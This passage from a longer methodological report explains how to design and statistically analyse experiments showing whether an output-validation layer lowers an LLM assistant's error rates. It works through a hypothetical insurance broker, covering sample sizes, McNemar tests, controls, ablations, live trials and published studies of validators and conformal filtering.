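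Lowering the temperature to make the model more consistent isn't a good substitute for a larger sample because, as Miller warns, it can change the average score as well as the variation. Suppose the assistant normally writes the right amount in a certain letter 70% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it would almost always write the right amount, and the test would miss an error that users see 30% of the time.

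The choice of grading model and prompt also adds variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring this variation made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the broker hopes a validator will cut the rate of wrong amounts from 2% to 1%. In a test of 100 letters, the expected number of errors would fall from two to one, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

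To plan the test, the broker has to choose two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of the planned size if it exists, often 80%. The required number of cases is then

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²
```

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If separate groups of letters go through the assistant with and without the validator, the variance is the sum of the variances for the two groups:

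0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0295

Dividing by 0.01² and multiplying by 2.80² gives about 2,300 letters in each group, or 4,600 altogether.

The broker can do better by scoring the same letters under both conditions. Some letters are difficult with or without the validator, and comparing each letter with itself removes much of that variation. In general,

```
variance of the difference = variance without + variance with − 2 × covariance
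```

The covariance is positive when the same letters tend to go wrong in both conditions. For right-or-wrong results, the formula becomes simpler. Let f be the share of requests that the validator fixes and b the share that it newly breaks. The error rate falls by f − b, and the variance of the difference is

f + b − (f − b)²

If the validator fixes 1.2% of requests and breaks 0.2%, the error rate falls by one percentage point and the variance is 0.014 − 0.0001 = 0.0139, less than half of 0.0295. The broker then needs about 1,100 letters, each scored once with the validator and once without.

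The table gives approximate sample sizes for other differences at the same significance level and power. The last column assumes that the validator fixes six requests for every one it breaks.

| Fall in the error rate | Cases in each of two separate groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 210 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 1,100 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 2,200 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 | 11,000 |

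Detecting that a rare error has halved takes far more cases than detecting the same change in a common one. The number of pairs also depends on how often the validator breaks a correct output. If it fixed 1.7% of requests and broke 0.7%, the error rate would still fall from 2% to 1%, but the test would need about 1,900 pairs. A pilot on letters set aside for tuning can give a rough estimate of both rates. All the figures assume independent requests, so the broker would need more letters if many of them concerned the same insurance claim.

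### The exact McNemar test

Suppose the broker runs 1,100 letters under both conditions and gets these results:

| | Right with the validator | Wrong with the validator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the validator | 1,076 | 2 | 1,078 |
| Wrong without the validator | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Total | 1,089 | 11 | 1,100 |

The error rate fell from 2% to 1%. McNemar's test uses only the 15 letters whose result changed, of which the validator fixed 13 and broke 2. If it made no difference to the error rate, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven:

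```
chance of 2 or fewer broken out of 15 = (1 + 15 + 105) / 2¹⁵ = 0.0037
two-sided p-value                     = 2 × 0.0037 = about 0.007
```

The p-value is well below 0.05. If the broker had ignored the pairing and compared 22 errors in 1,100 with 11 in 1,100, it would have been about 0.054, just short of significance. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so the broker should also report an interval. A normal approximation gives a fall in the error rate of between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points.

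Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too conservative. They calculated its false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no real difference. The average was 2%, well below the permitted 5%, so the test misses real differences more often than necessary. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. For the broker, that probability is 105/2¹⁵, or 0.003, and the p-value falls to 0.004.

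The choice between the exact and mid-p tests can matter when few results change. In one medical example, seven children got worse after treatment and one got better. The exact p-value was 0.070 and the mid-p value was 0.039. The exact test guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%. The mid-p test doesn't guarantee this, but its rate never exceeded 5% in any of the scenarios. Either test is defensible if the broker chooses it before seeing the results.

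### Looking harder where errors are likely

When errors are rare, most of the labels from a random sample go to outputs with nothing wrong. A tester can instead label extra suspicious outputs and reweight the results. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this approach for online content. The method uses a risk score to choose which items to review, but never as the label itself, and weights each reviewed item by one divided by its chance of selection.

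Suppose the broker's grader flags 474 of 10,000 explanations. Staff label 300 of the flagged ones and find 114 errors. They also label 300 of the other 9,526 and find one error. Pooling the labels gives a meaningless error rate of 19%. Weighting each group by its share of all explanations gives

0.0474 × 38% + 0.9526 × 0.33% = 2.1%

With the same 600 labels, this design's margin of error is on average about half that of a random sample. But the single error in the unflagged group adds 0.3 points to the estimate, because each label there represents about 32 explanations. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that extreme weights can make such estimates unstable. The broker should therefore never skip the unflagged group or label too few explanations from it.

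Reweighting can change an estimate substantially. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of add-ons for AI agents, deliberately included extra add-ons of the kinds most likely to have flaws. The share with a vulnerability was 38.7% in the sample and 27.3% after reweighting.

For still rarer failures, a tester may need to change how the model generates its test outputs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use signals inside the model to identify unfinished responses that seem likely to end in failure. They sample more heavily from these, then weight the results to estimate the probability of failure under normal sampling.

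### Many categories and many models

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the broker compares 12 independent categories of harm, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). At the uncorrected 10% level that OpenAI used for its GPT-5.6 Sol forecasts, 20 categories could produce two false alarms on average. The two significant changes OpenAI reported may be real, but they are weak evidence on their own.

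The Holm correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% across the whole set of comparisons. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and the tester stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. If the broker's p-values were 0.007 for wrong amounts, 0.03 for unsupported claims and 0.20 for rude phrasing, only the result for wrong amounts would count as significant. Wan and colleagues applied this correction to the gap between Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the HarmBench classifier, which had an uncorrected p-value of 0.03.

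Rankings need similar care, because ranking six models means comparing 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models and concludes that ranking claims require pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. The broker can keep the correction small by choosing one main error rate before the test and treating the other error rates as exploratory.

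### When to stop

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look significant also produces false alarms. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated tosses of a fair coin and tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests was "significant" in 16.5% of the simulations, although each test used the 5% level.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases in advance and test once. If grading is expensive, the broker can instead plan to check the results several times, using a stricter threshold than for a single check. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method from clinical trials that uses the same threshold at every check. With five equally spaced checks, that threshold is about 0.016 instead of 0.05. The maximum number of cases has to be somewhat larger than with a single check,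 but the test may end early if the improvement is large.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require testers to decide in advance when to check the results. After each new case, the method calculates the probability that the full test would reach significance if there were no real effect in the remaining cases. The tester can stop once that probability is high enough.

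A test can also stop when its margin of error is small enough for the decision. Arviv and colleagues tried this on a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text. Stopping at a margin of 2.5 percentage points reduced computation by 80%. That margin may be fine for accuracy scores, but it would be too wide to detect a fall in a failure rate from 2% to 1%.

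## What experiment shows that an output-validation layer lowers error rates?

An output-validation layer can pass an answer, block it, repair it (for example, by correcting an amount to match the source document) or have the model regenerate it. Each action affects the errors that reach users differently, so an experiment has to count the errors in what users receive, not just the faulty answers the validator flags.

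### One validator, several error rates

Suppose the broker's assistant answers 10,000 requests about insurers' letters, and 400 of the answers are faulty. The validator flags 320 of these and wrongly flags 480 of the 9,600 good answers. If it blocks everything it flags, it delivers 9,200 answers, of which 80 are faulty. The residual error rate is 0.8% of requests, or 0.87% of delivered answers.

The broker could instead have the model regenerate the 800 flagged answers once and deliver the new ones unchecked. A letter that caused one error may well cause another, so suppose the new answers are faulty for half of the 320 that were faulty before and for 4% of the 480 that were good. Those 160 and 19 faulty answers, plus the 80 that the validator missed, make about 259, or 2.6%.

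| | No validator | Block | Regenerate once | Regenerate, check again, then block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers delivered | 10,000 | 9,200 | 10,000 | about 9,826 |
| Faulty answers delivered | 400 | 80 | about 259 | about 116 |
| Errors per request | 4.0% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Errors per delivered answer | 4.0% | 0.87% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Correct answers delivered | 9,600 | 9,120 | about 9,741 | about 9,710 |

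(The last column assumes that the validator is as accurate on the new answers as on the old ones, which is probably optimistic for letters that have already caused trouble.)

Blocking leaves the fewest faulty answers, but it also wrongly blocks 480 correct ones, so customers get fewer correct answers than with no validator. Regenerating once delivers the most correct answers, but also over three times as many faulty ones as blocking.

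For a validator that only blocks, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that links the figures:

```
errors per delivered answer = e × (1 − c) / (1 − b)
```

Here e is the share of answers that are faulty before validation, c is the share of faulty answers caught and b is the share of all answers blocked. For the broker, the residual error rate is 0.04 × 0.2 / 0.92, or 0.87%. Once e and b are fixed, this rate depends only on c, so a vendor who reports both a higher catch rate and a lower residual error rate is reporting the same improvement twice. Raising c also lowers the residual rate by less when errors are rare. Catching another 10% of faulty answers would lower the broker's rate by 0.43 percentage points, but by only 0.04 points if errors were a tenth as common and the validator blocked the same share of answers. A fair comparison of two validators therefore tests both on the same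 requests.

Some systems regenerate until the validator accepts an answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit as "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the model's own accuracy. The broker's gain would be 99.1% − 96%, or about 3 percentage points. In tests where 12 models checked each other's answers, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three. Models also improved more with a checker from a different model family than when they checked their own answers.

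The prediction is exact only if all requests are equally difficult. If half of the model's attempts at a letter were faulty, the broker's validator would accept 20% of the faulty attempts and 95% of the good ones, so about 17% of the accepted attempts would be faulty, however many times the model tried.

### Other outcomes to report

Repairing or regenerating can introduce errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, split the change in errors into parts that apply equally well to a validator:

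```
faulty answers after = faulty before − fixed + newly broken − faulty answers withheld
```

For the broker, blocking gives 400 − 320 = 80, and regenerating once gives 400 − 160 + 19 = 259.

Newly broken answers matter most when errors are rare, because there are more good answers to break. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for models to check and correct their own reasoning. It corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the right ones. At those rates, the method reduces errors only if more than about 27% of answers start out wrong. Applied to the broker's 10,000 answers, it would fix 43 and break 374, raising the number of faulty answers from 400 to 731.

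A checker can do similar damage when people act on its advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports on a language model that commented on clinicians' notes in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 visits found actively harmful advice in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's original notes was completely gone from the final notes. Counting only these removed risks would have missed the harm the tool introduced.

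Users also care whether they can finish their task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested validators for AI agents that control a physical or simulated body. Without a validator, an agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. The mildest validator lowered this to 59.2%, and one that wrongly flagged about 27% of safe instructions lowered it to 45.2%. With most of the validators, the agent took 0.9 to 2.2 times as long as it did without one, but with the slowest it took 20 times as long.

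The validator uses computing power and may create work for people. If the broker's staff spend five minutes on each blocked answer, 800 blocks take about 67 hours. That is 12.5 minutes for each of the 320 faulty answers stopped, which is worthwhile if a wrong payment takes an hour to sort out.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines errors and missing answers in a single score:

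```
utility = delivery rate × (share of delivered answers that are correct − t)
```

The threshold t is the lowest chance of being correct at which an answer is still worth having. Withholding every answer scores zero, whereas the error rate among delivered answers would be undefined. In the broker's case, 60% of the blocked answers were correct, so blocking scores higher than no validator only when t is above 0.6, meaning the broker would rather have no answer than one with a 60% chance of being right.

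### Keeping the grader independent

If the broker measured errors with the same validator that blocks outputs, the measured error rate would fall from 8% to zero after blocking, although the true rate fell only from 4% to 0.87%.

A test can't show that a validator lowers an error rate if the error never occurs without it. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, reports a test with this weakness. Grid-Mind is an assistant for engineers who assess new connections to the power grid, and two of its checks aim to stop the model from inventing numbers. Shamseldein found no invented numbers with or without those checks. But the system's own scanner looked for them, so it could have missed the same inventions in both conditions. The test also used only 8 prompts for one model and 10 for another. Even with a perfect scanner, finding no errors in 8 prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as 31%.

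A system and its grader can also be less independent than they appear. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which is mainly about search systems, warns that a system can absorb parts of its grader's method through shared training data or design choices, even when separate teams build the two. It suggests human labels as a safeguard. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) also recommends keeping one measure that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For the broker, this could be the number of payments that the accounts department later has to correct.

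The experiment needs to measure the grader's own errors separately with and without the validator, because a change in style alone can change how often the grader raises false alarms. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 9.3 percentage points in unsupported assertions between two prompts. A reference grader, also a language model, measured a difference of 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The scorer was this far off even though it agreed with its reference labels 92% of the time overall.

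### Setting up the comparison

The broker should write a separate hypothesis for each kind of error before the test. One might be that, for letters arriving over the next three months, regenerating flagged answers will lower the share of requests that end in a wrong amount. It helps to include an error that the validator shouldn't affect, such as rude phrasing when the software only checks amounts. If that error also appears to fall, the grader or the sample is probably at fault.

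Written predictions also stop testers from reporting only their successes. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, recorded 83 testable statements before running experiments on language models used as graders. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their numerical threshold and 50 had results in the predicted direction. They kept the record in a private repository, but a public one would have been stronger evidence.

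The model should then answer each request once, and the broker should save the answers. One copy goes straight to grading, and another goes through the validator first. Because both conditions start from identical answers, random differences between two runs of the model can't be mistaken for an effect of the validator. Using the same answers also permits a paired test, which needs fewer requests.

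The broker can keep the graders blind to the condition by mixing the original answers with the repaired and regenerated ones in random order. Each distinct text needs only one label. If a grader labelled both copies of an unchanged answer and the labels differed, the difference would look like an error that the validator had fixed or created.

The final test must use requests that played no part in tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) suggests planting cases where success is itself a warning that this rule has been broken. For example, the broker could add a letter offering £900 to the final set and deliberately record the expected amount as £950. If a tuned assistant answers £950, the answers have leaked. (The broker would leave this letter out of the error rate.)

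### Controls

Comparing error rates with and without the validator shows whether errors fell, but not why. Any improvement might come from the extra attempt, the extra computation or an instruction that the broker could have put in the prompt.

A better prompt is often the easiest alternative to a validator. If the validator rejects amounts that don't appear in the letter, the broker can instead tell the assistant to copy amounts exactly. Suppose that instruction alone cuts the faulty answers from 400 to 250. To beat the prompt, the validator has to leave fewer than 250 faulty answers. The broker should also test the two together, because the errors that remain after the prompt change may be harder for the validator to catch.

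Another control regenerates 800 answers chosen at random. With the same prompt and settings, a new answer is as likely to be faulty as the original, so the expected number of faulty answers stays at 400. If the validator does no better, its flags aren't helping. When the validator's feedback includes a request to revise, the control should include one too, because such a request can change answers even without information about what is wrong.

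Kumar and colleagues tested this by having a model revise its answers after feedback from a judge (another language model), then scoring the results with a program or answer key. The table shows the share of instructions followed on IFEval and the share of school maths problems solved on GSM8K.

| | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 88% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 69% |
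| Feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task | 70% | 85% |
| Feedback from a judge that could see the task | 88% | 86% |
| Perfectly accurate feedback | 90% | 91% |

On IFEval, the judge that could see the task seemed to help, but simply telling the model to revise produced most of the same gain. On GSM8K, the same judge did much better than the revise-only control, but the model still did worse than it had before revising. Comparing the judge with only the original results or only the control would have led to the wrong conclusion on one of the tests.

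Feedback from the judge that couldn't see the task did harm mostly by leading the model to break instructions it had already followed. On IFEval, the model fixed 90 instructions and broke 331 after this feedback, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken in the revise-only control. The judge hadn't mentioned 146 of the 331, which the model broke while editing something else. A test of repairs should therefore regrade the whole answer, not just the part the validator flagged.

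On a smaller set of IFEval answers, repeated rounds of that judge's feedback lowered the share of instructions followed from 85% to 73% after one round and 68% after three. The broker should test the same number of rounds that the product will use. The choice of judge also matters, since a different model that could see the task improved results on both GSM8K and IFEval.

A control with perfect feedback separates detection from repair. Suppose the broker used the reference labels to flag exactly the 400 faulty answers and regenerated each one once. If half were still faulty, 200 errors would remain. A more accurate validator could not lower that number with a single regeneration, so the broker would need a better way to correct answers.

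The last control uses the validator's computing budget for something else, such as longer reasoning or a majority vote over several answers. *PAG* (2025) compares generating K answers and correcting each once with generating 2K fresh answers, using majority voting in both cases. On a maths test, a small model that had learned to correct itself did better with K = 8 than fresh sampling did with K = 32, at about a quarter of the computation. A comparison with a single uncorrected answer couldn't have shown that self-correction was clearly the better use of computation there.

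### Removing one check at a time

Many validators combine several checks. An ablation removes one of them and measures what changes, but this can be misleading if the checks overlap. Suppose the broker has a rule that looks for the amount in the letter and a second model that reviews the whole answer:

| Checks switched on | Faulty answers delivered |
|---|---|
| Neither | 400 |
| Rule only | 180 |
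| Second model only | 200 |
| Both | 150 |

Together, the rule and the second model stop 250 faulty answers, but removing only the rule from the full validator adds 50, and removing only the second model adds 30. These increases are small because the two checks mostly catch the same errors. The broker might drop both as barely useful if it looked only at the separate removals. If their misses were independent, using both would leave about 90 faulty answers (400 × 0.45 × 0.5) instead of 150.

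Checks that work in different ways may share fewer errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that errors were more independent between a check based on the model's internal activity and a separate model that read the text than between two models that both read the text. Combining the two kinds of check gave the best results.

Testing every combination of features reveals these interactions. Kumar and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four grader features on the same 166 answers. When the grader was a language model, the whole increase in the share of errors found came from showing it the source document. Giving it a list of the requirements reduced false alarms the most. Showing it the user's question improved neither measure.

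Ten checks would give 1,024 on/off combinations. If the validator only blocks answers, the broker can run each check once on the saved answers and calculate the result of every combination from the recorded flags. If the validator also repairs answers, the broker has to run the combinations themselves, because one check may change the text that the next one receives.

### How much usefulness to give up

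A validator can always reduce the number of faulty answers by blocking more, so the broker should decide before the test how much usefulness it is willing to lose. Medical researchers call such a limit a non-inferiority margin. If the broker accepted a fall of up to 2 percentage points in the share of requests that end with a correct answer, blocking would exceed that limit. It removes 80% of the errors but lowers the share by 4.8 points, from 96.0% to 91.2%.

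The validator passes only if the whole confidence interval stays within the limit. Suppose a small test finds a loss of 1 point, with an interval from a gain of 1 to a loss of 3. The loss isn't statistically significant, but the validator still fails because the true loss could be 3 points, which is over the limit.

### Errors against delivery rate

Most validators give each answer a risk score and flag answers that score above a threshold. Changing the threshold changes both the error rate and the delivery rate, so a single result applies to only one threshold. The table shows how the broker's results might vary with the threshold if the validator blocks the answers it flags.

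| Setting | Faulty answers blocked | Good answers blocked | Delivery rate | Errors per delivered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 0 | 0 | 100% | 4.0% |
| Lenient | 200 | 100 | 97% | 2.1% |
| Medium | 320 | 480 | 92% | 0.87% |
| Strict | 360 | 1,640 | 80% | 0.5% |

Plotting the last two columns gives a risk–coverage curve. Suppose a rival validator delivers 80% of answers, and 0.7% of those contain errors. The broker's validator does better at the same delivery rate, with an error rate of 0.5%, even though its medium setting has a higher error rate than the rival.

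Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing methods at matched delivery rates because blocking answers at random also lowers errors per request. If the broker blocked 800 random answers, about 32 would be faulty, and errors per request would fall from 4.0% to 3.7%, but errors per delivered answer would stay at 4.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also used matched rates to find out why models trained to abstain made fewer errors than ordinary models with an external confidence check. The strongest external check was about as good as the trained models at choosing which answers to withhold. On average, 84% to 85% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The trained models' remaining advantage came from giving more correct answers.

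*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares ranking a small model's answers by their average probability with asking the model to check them. On a science test, with 80% of answers delivered, self-checking cut the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. With the error rate capped at 10%, it raised the share of answers delivered from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, self-checking cut the error rate at 80% delivery only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another simple probability score did better, at 37.5%.

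The area under the curve summarises all the settings in one number, but it includes delivery rates that no broker would accept. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) therefore also reports the error rate at 80% and 90% delivery. The broker should choose the threshold on the tuning data, not on the curve from the final test.

### Testing on live traffic

A test on saved answers can't show how users react when the validator blocks or changes an answer. The safest first step towards a live test is shadow mode, in which the validator records what it would have done while users still receive the original answers.

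*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes running a validator on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025, without blocking any of them. The validator checked for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and would have refused 0.05% of requests. A first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second one that needed more computation, so the system used only 3.5% as much compute as an earlier version. These figures help a developer plan for cost and disruption, but someone still has to label the answers to find out how many flags were right.

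The next step is to switch the validator on for some users at random. The assignment should be by user, not by request, because people learn from a validator's reactions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a language model that reviewed clinicians' notes and decisions in Nairobi. In each clinic, a random half of the clinicians saw the tool's warnings, while it ran silently for the rest. The tool checked people's work instead of another model's, but the same design would suit a validator.

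Among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of visits that initially set off a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study, apparently because the clinicians learned to avoid triggering them. If each clinician had seen warnings in some visits but not others, that learning would have improved the control visits too and made the benefit look smaller.

Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that saw the warnings. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the reductions were 19% and 22%. The tool ran on GPT-4o, from the same developer, so the two models may have applied some of the same criteria for good treatment. The clinics also tracked how many visits ended with a serious warning still in place. This can show whether clinicians acted on the warnings, but it relies on the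 checker's own flags, so a fall isn't independent evidence of better care.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a trial of nearly the same tool with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because patients were unevenly distributed. One clinic, for example, had 24 patients in the control group and 329 in the tool group. Agweyu and colleagues caution that they had set no non-inferiority limit in advance, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the tool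 is equally safe.

Companies that can't run two versions side by side for long can use a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group starts without the validator and the groups switch to it one after another, in random order. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* explains that the results without the treatment therefore come from earlier dates, on average, than the results with it.

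Suppose the broker has four equally busy offices and, starting in the second month, switches on a useless validator in one more office each month. Meanwhile, insurers adopt clearer templates, and the error rate in every office falls steadily from 4% in the first month to 2% in the fifth. Across all five months, the pooled error rate is 3.5% without the validator and 2.5% with it. Comparing offices within the same month would correctly show no difference. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn that this staggered design is more vulnerable to such trends than an ordinary parallel trial, especially with a few dissimilar groups. The broker should use it only if a parallel trial isn't practical.

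### Auditing what the validator passes

After launch, staff will tend to review only the answers that the validator flags. In the broker's case, they would find 320 real errors and 480 false alarms, but none of the 80 errors that the validator passed. They might conclude that it catches every error, when it catches 80%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that giving the definitive test only to patients with a positive first result overstates the share of cases that the first test finds.

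The remedy is to label a random sample of the passed answers as well. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* adds that the sample must be large enough to contain some misses. If the broker audits 500 of the 9,200 passed answers and finds four faulty ones, the true error rate among all the passed answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.0%. The validator would then have missed about 30 to 190 errors, for a catch rate of 63% to 92%. If the broker audits 2,000 answers and finds 17 errors, the catch rate range narrows to 72% to 87%.

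When errors are rare, auditing extra high-risk answers and reweighting the results gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. The weights can also account for how many people each answer reaches. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* weights each item by how often users saw it, so an error in a template sent to 50 customers would count 50 times.

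### A protocol for the broker

1. Write down the error, the action the validator will take, the expected reduction and the largest acceptable loss of correct answers. Publish the plan or give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
2. Draw a random sample of real letters and keep all letters about one claim together. Use part of the sample to tune the prompt, validator and threshold, and lock the rest away.
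3. Run a pilot on the tuning letters to estimate how many answers the validator fixes and breaks, then calculate the size of the final test.
4. Generate and save one original answer for each letter in the final test. Run the validator and the controls from those answers, recording every flag, delay and cost.
5. Have people who don't know the condition grade each distinct answer against the letter. If a model does some of the grading, check its errors separately for each condition.
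6. Report all the outcomes with confidence intervals, including the answers that the validator broke. Compare rival validators at the same delivery rate, and test combinations of checks.
7. If the validator passes, run it silently on live traffic for a few weeks and label random samples of both flagged and passed answers.
8. Switch it on for a random half of users. Compare the two groups on correct answers, completed tasks and later corrections, allowing for the fact that each user sends many requests.
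9. Keep the validator only if errors fall and the loss of correct answers stays within the limit. Continue the random audits, and repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the validator.

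## What have tests of output-validation layers found?

Most published tests of validators report fewer errors with the validator than without it, but almost none meet every requirement in the broker's protocol. Often the grader isn't independent enough of the validator, or the test doesn't count the correct output that the validator also removes.

### Withholding claims with a statistical guarantee

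Conformal factuality deletes doubtful claims from answers so that a chosen share of the answers, such as 95%, have no unsupported claims left. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced the method in 2024, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarises it. One version works like this:

1. Split each of n practice answers into claims, and have a grader mark each claim as supported or unsupported.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, calculated without the grader's marks.
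3. For each answer, record the highest score of any unsupported claim.
4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × target, rounded up. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below it.

With 30 practice answers and a target of 90%, the position is 31 × 0.9 = 27.9, so the threshold is the 28th score.

If new requests resemble the practice ones, a filtered answer has at least the target chance of containing no unsupported claims. This holds even if the confidence score is poor, because the threshold then rises until little text is left, and an empty answer counts as fully supported. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a filter can meet its guarantee but keep too few claims to be useful.

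In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured how much text is lost. GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from three datasets after searching Wikipedia up to three times. The confidence score depended on how similar each claim was to the passages found. The table shows the results for a 95% target.

| Model and dataset | Questions that still got an answer | Claims kept | Delivered answers that were fully supported |
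|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

Without the filter, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions were fully supported. Per 100 questions, the filter therefore cut answers with an unsupported claim from 35 to about 2, but it also cut fully supported answers from 65 to about 15. That loss would be too large for most products. Similarity to a passage is probably a weak signal of support, since a claim that the insurer will pay £1,850 looks much like a letter that offers £1,240.

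In four of the six settings, slightly fewer than 95% of the delivered answers were fully supported. The guarantee still holds because it also counts empty answers, but a customer could easily misread "95%" as applying only to the answers they see.

The figures are also rough because each setting had only 60 questions. Rehman and Yeh randomly split these into practice and test halves 100 times, so the 89% is based on roughly ten answered questions. Each model family also graded its own claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) similarly uses a small OpenAI model to label claims. A guarantee that relies on such labels covers only the errors the grader can detect.

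The method's original guarantee is an average over all requests, so it can fail badly on one topic. A 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues gives guarantees for subgroups of prompts. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes another extension for reasoning, where deleting one step of an argument can leave a later step without support. This extension relies on a map of which claims depend on which, but that map may not be available in practice.

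### Deleting, replacing or rewriting claims

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways of dealing with an unsupported claim: deleting it, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. The tests used the human-labelled answers in RAGTruth. A detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers, and a second model checked each claim in the flagged answers against the source. Three models then judged every version of each answer.

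| | Original | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination found by Qwen 2.5 | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucination found by Llama 3.1 | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucination found by Gemma 2 | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64% | about 75% | 80% |

All the judges ranked the methods in the same order, and the team had fixed its main comparisons before calculating the outcomes. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Deletion lowered the rate by 39 percentage points when Qwen was the judge, but the same Qwen model had chosen which claims to delete. The fall was only 4 points when the judge was Gemma, which flagged nearly everything.

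The judges were unreliable when compared with human labels. Qwen flagged 74% of the original answers that people had marked as clean. If its true and false positive rates had stayed the same after deletion, it would have flagged at least 74% of the shortened answers, however accurate they were. It flagged 54%, so its false positive rate must have fallen, and that fall accounts for some of the apparent improvement.

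A control that deleted claims at random would also have helped, because the deletion method removed 38% of all claims, and deleting that share at random would remove the unsupported claim from about 38% of the answers that contain only one. The checker did better than random selection, flagging 86% of the claims that human labelers marked as unsupported and 27% of the others. But three in five of its flags were wrong, and the system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that the detector had flagged by mistake.

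The share of text kept doesn't measure quality either. In one restaurant description, the replacement method swapped a claim about the ambience for a claim that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming", which counts as retained content in the study.

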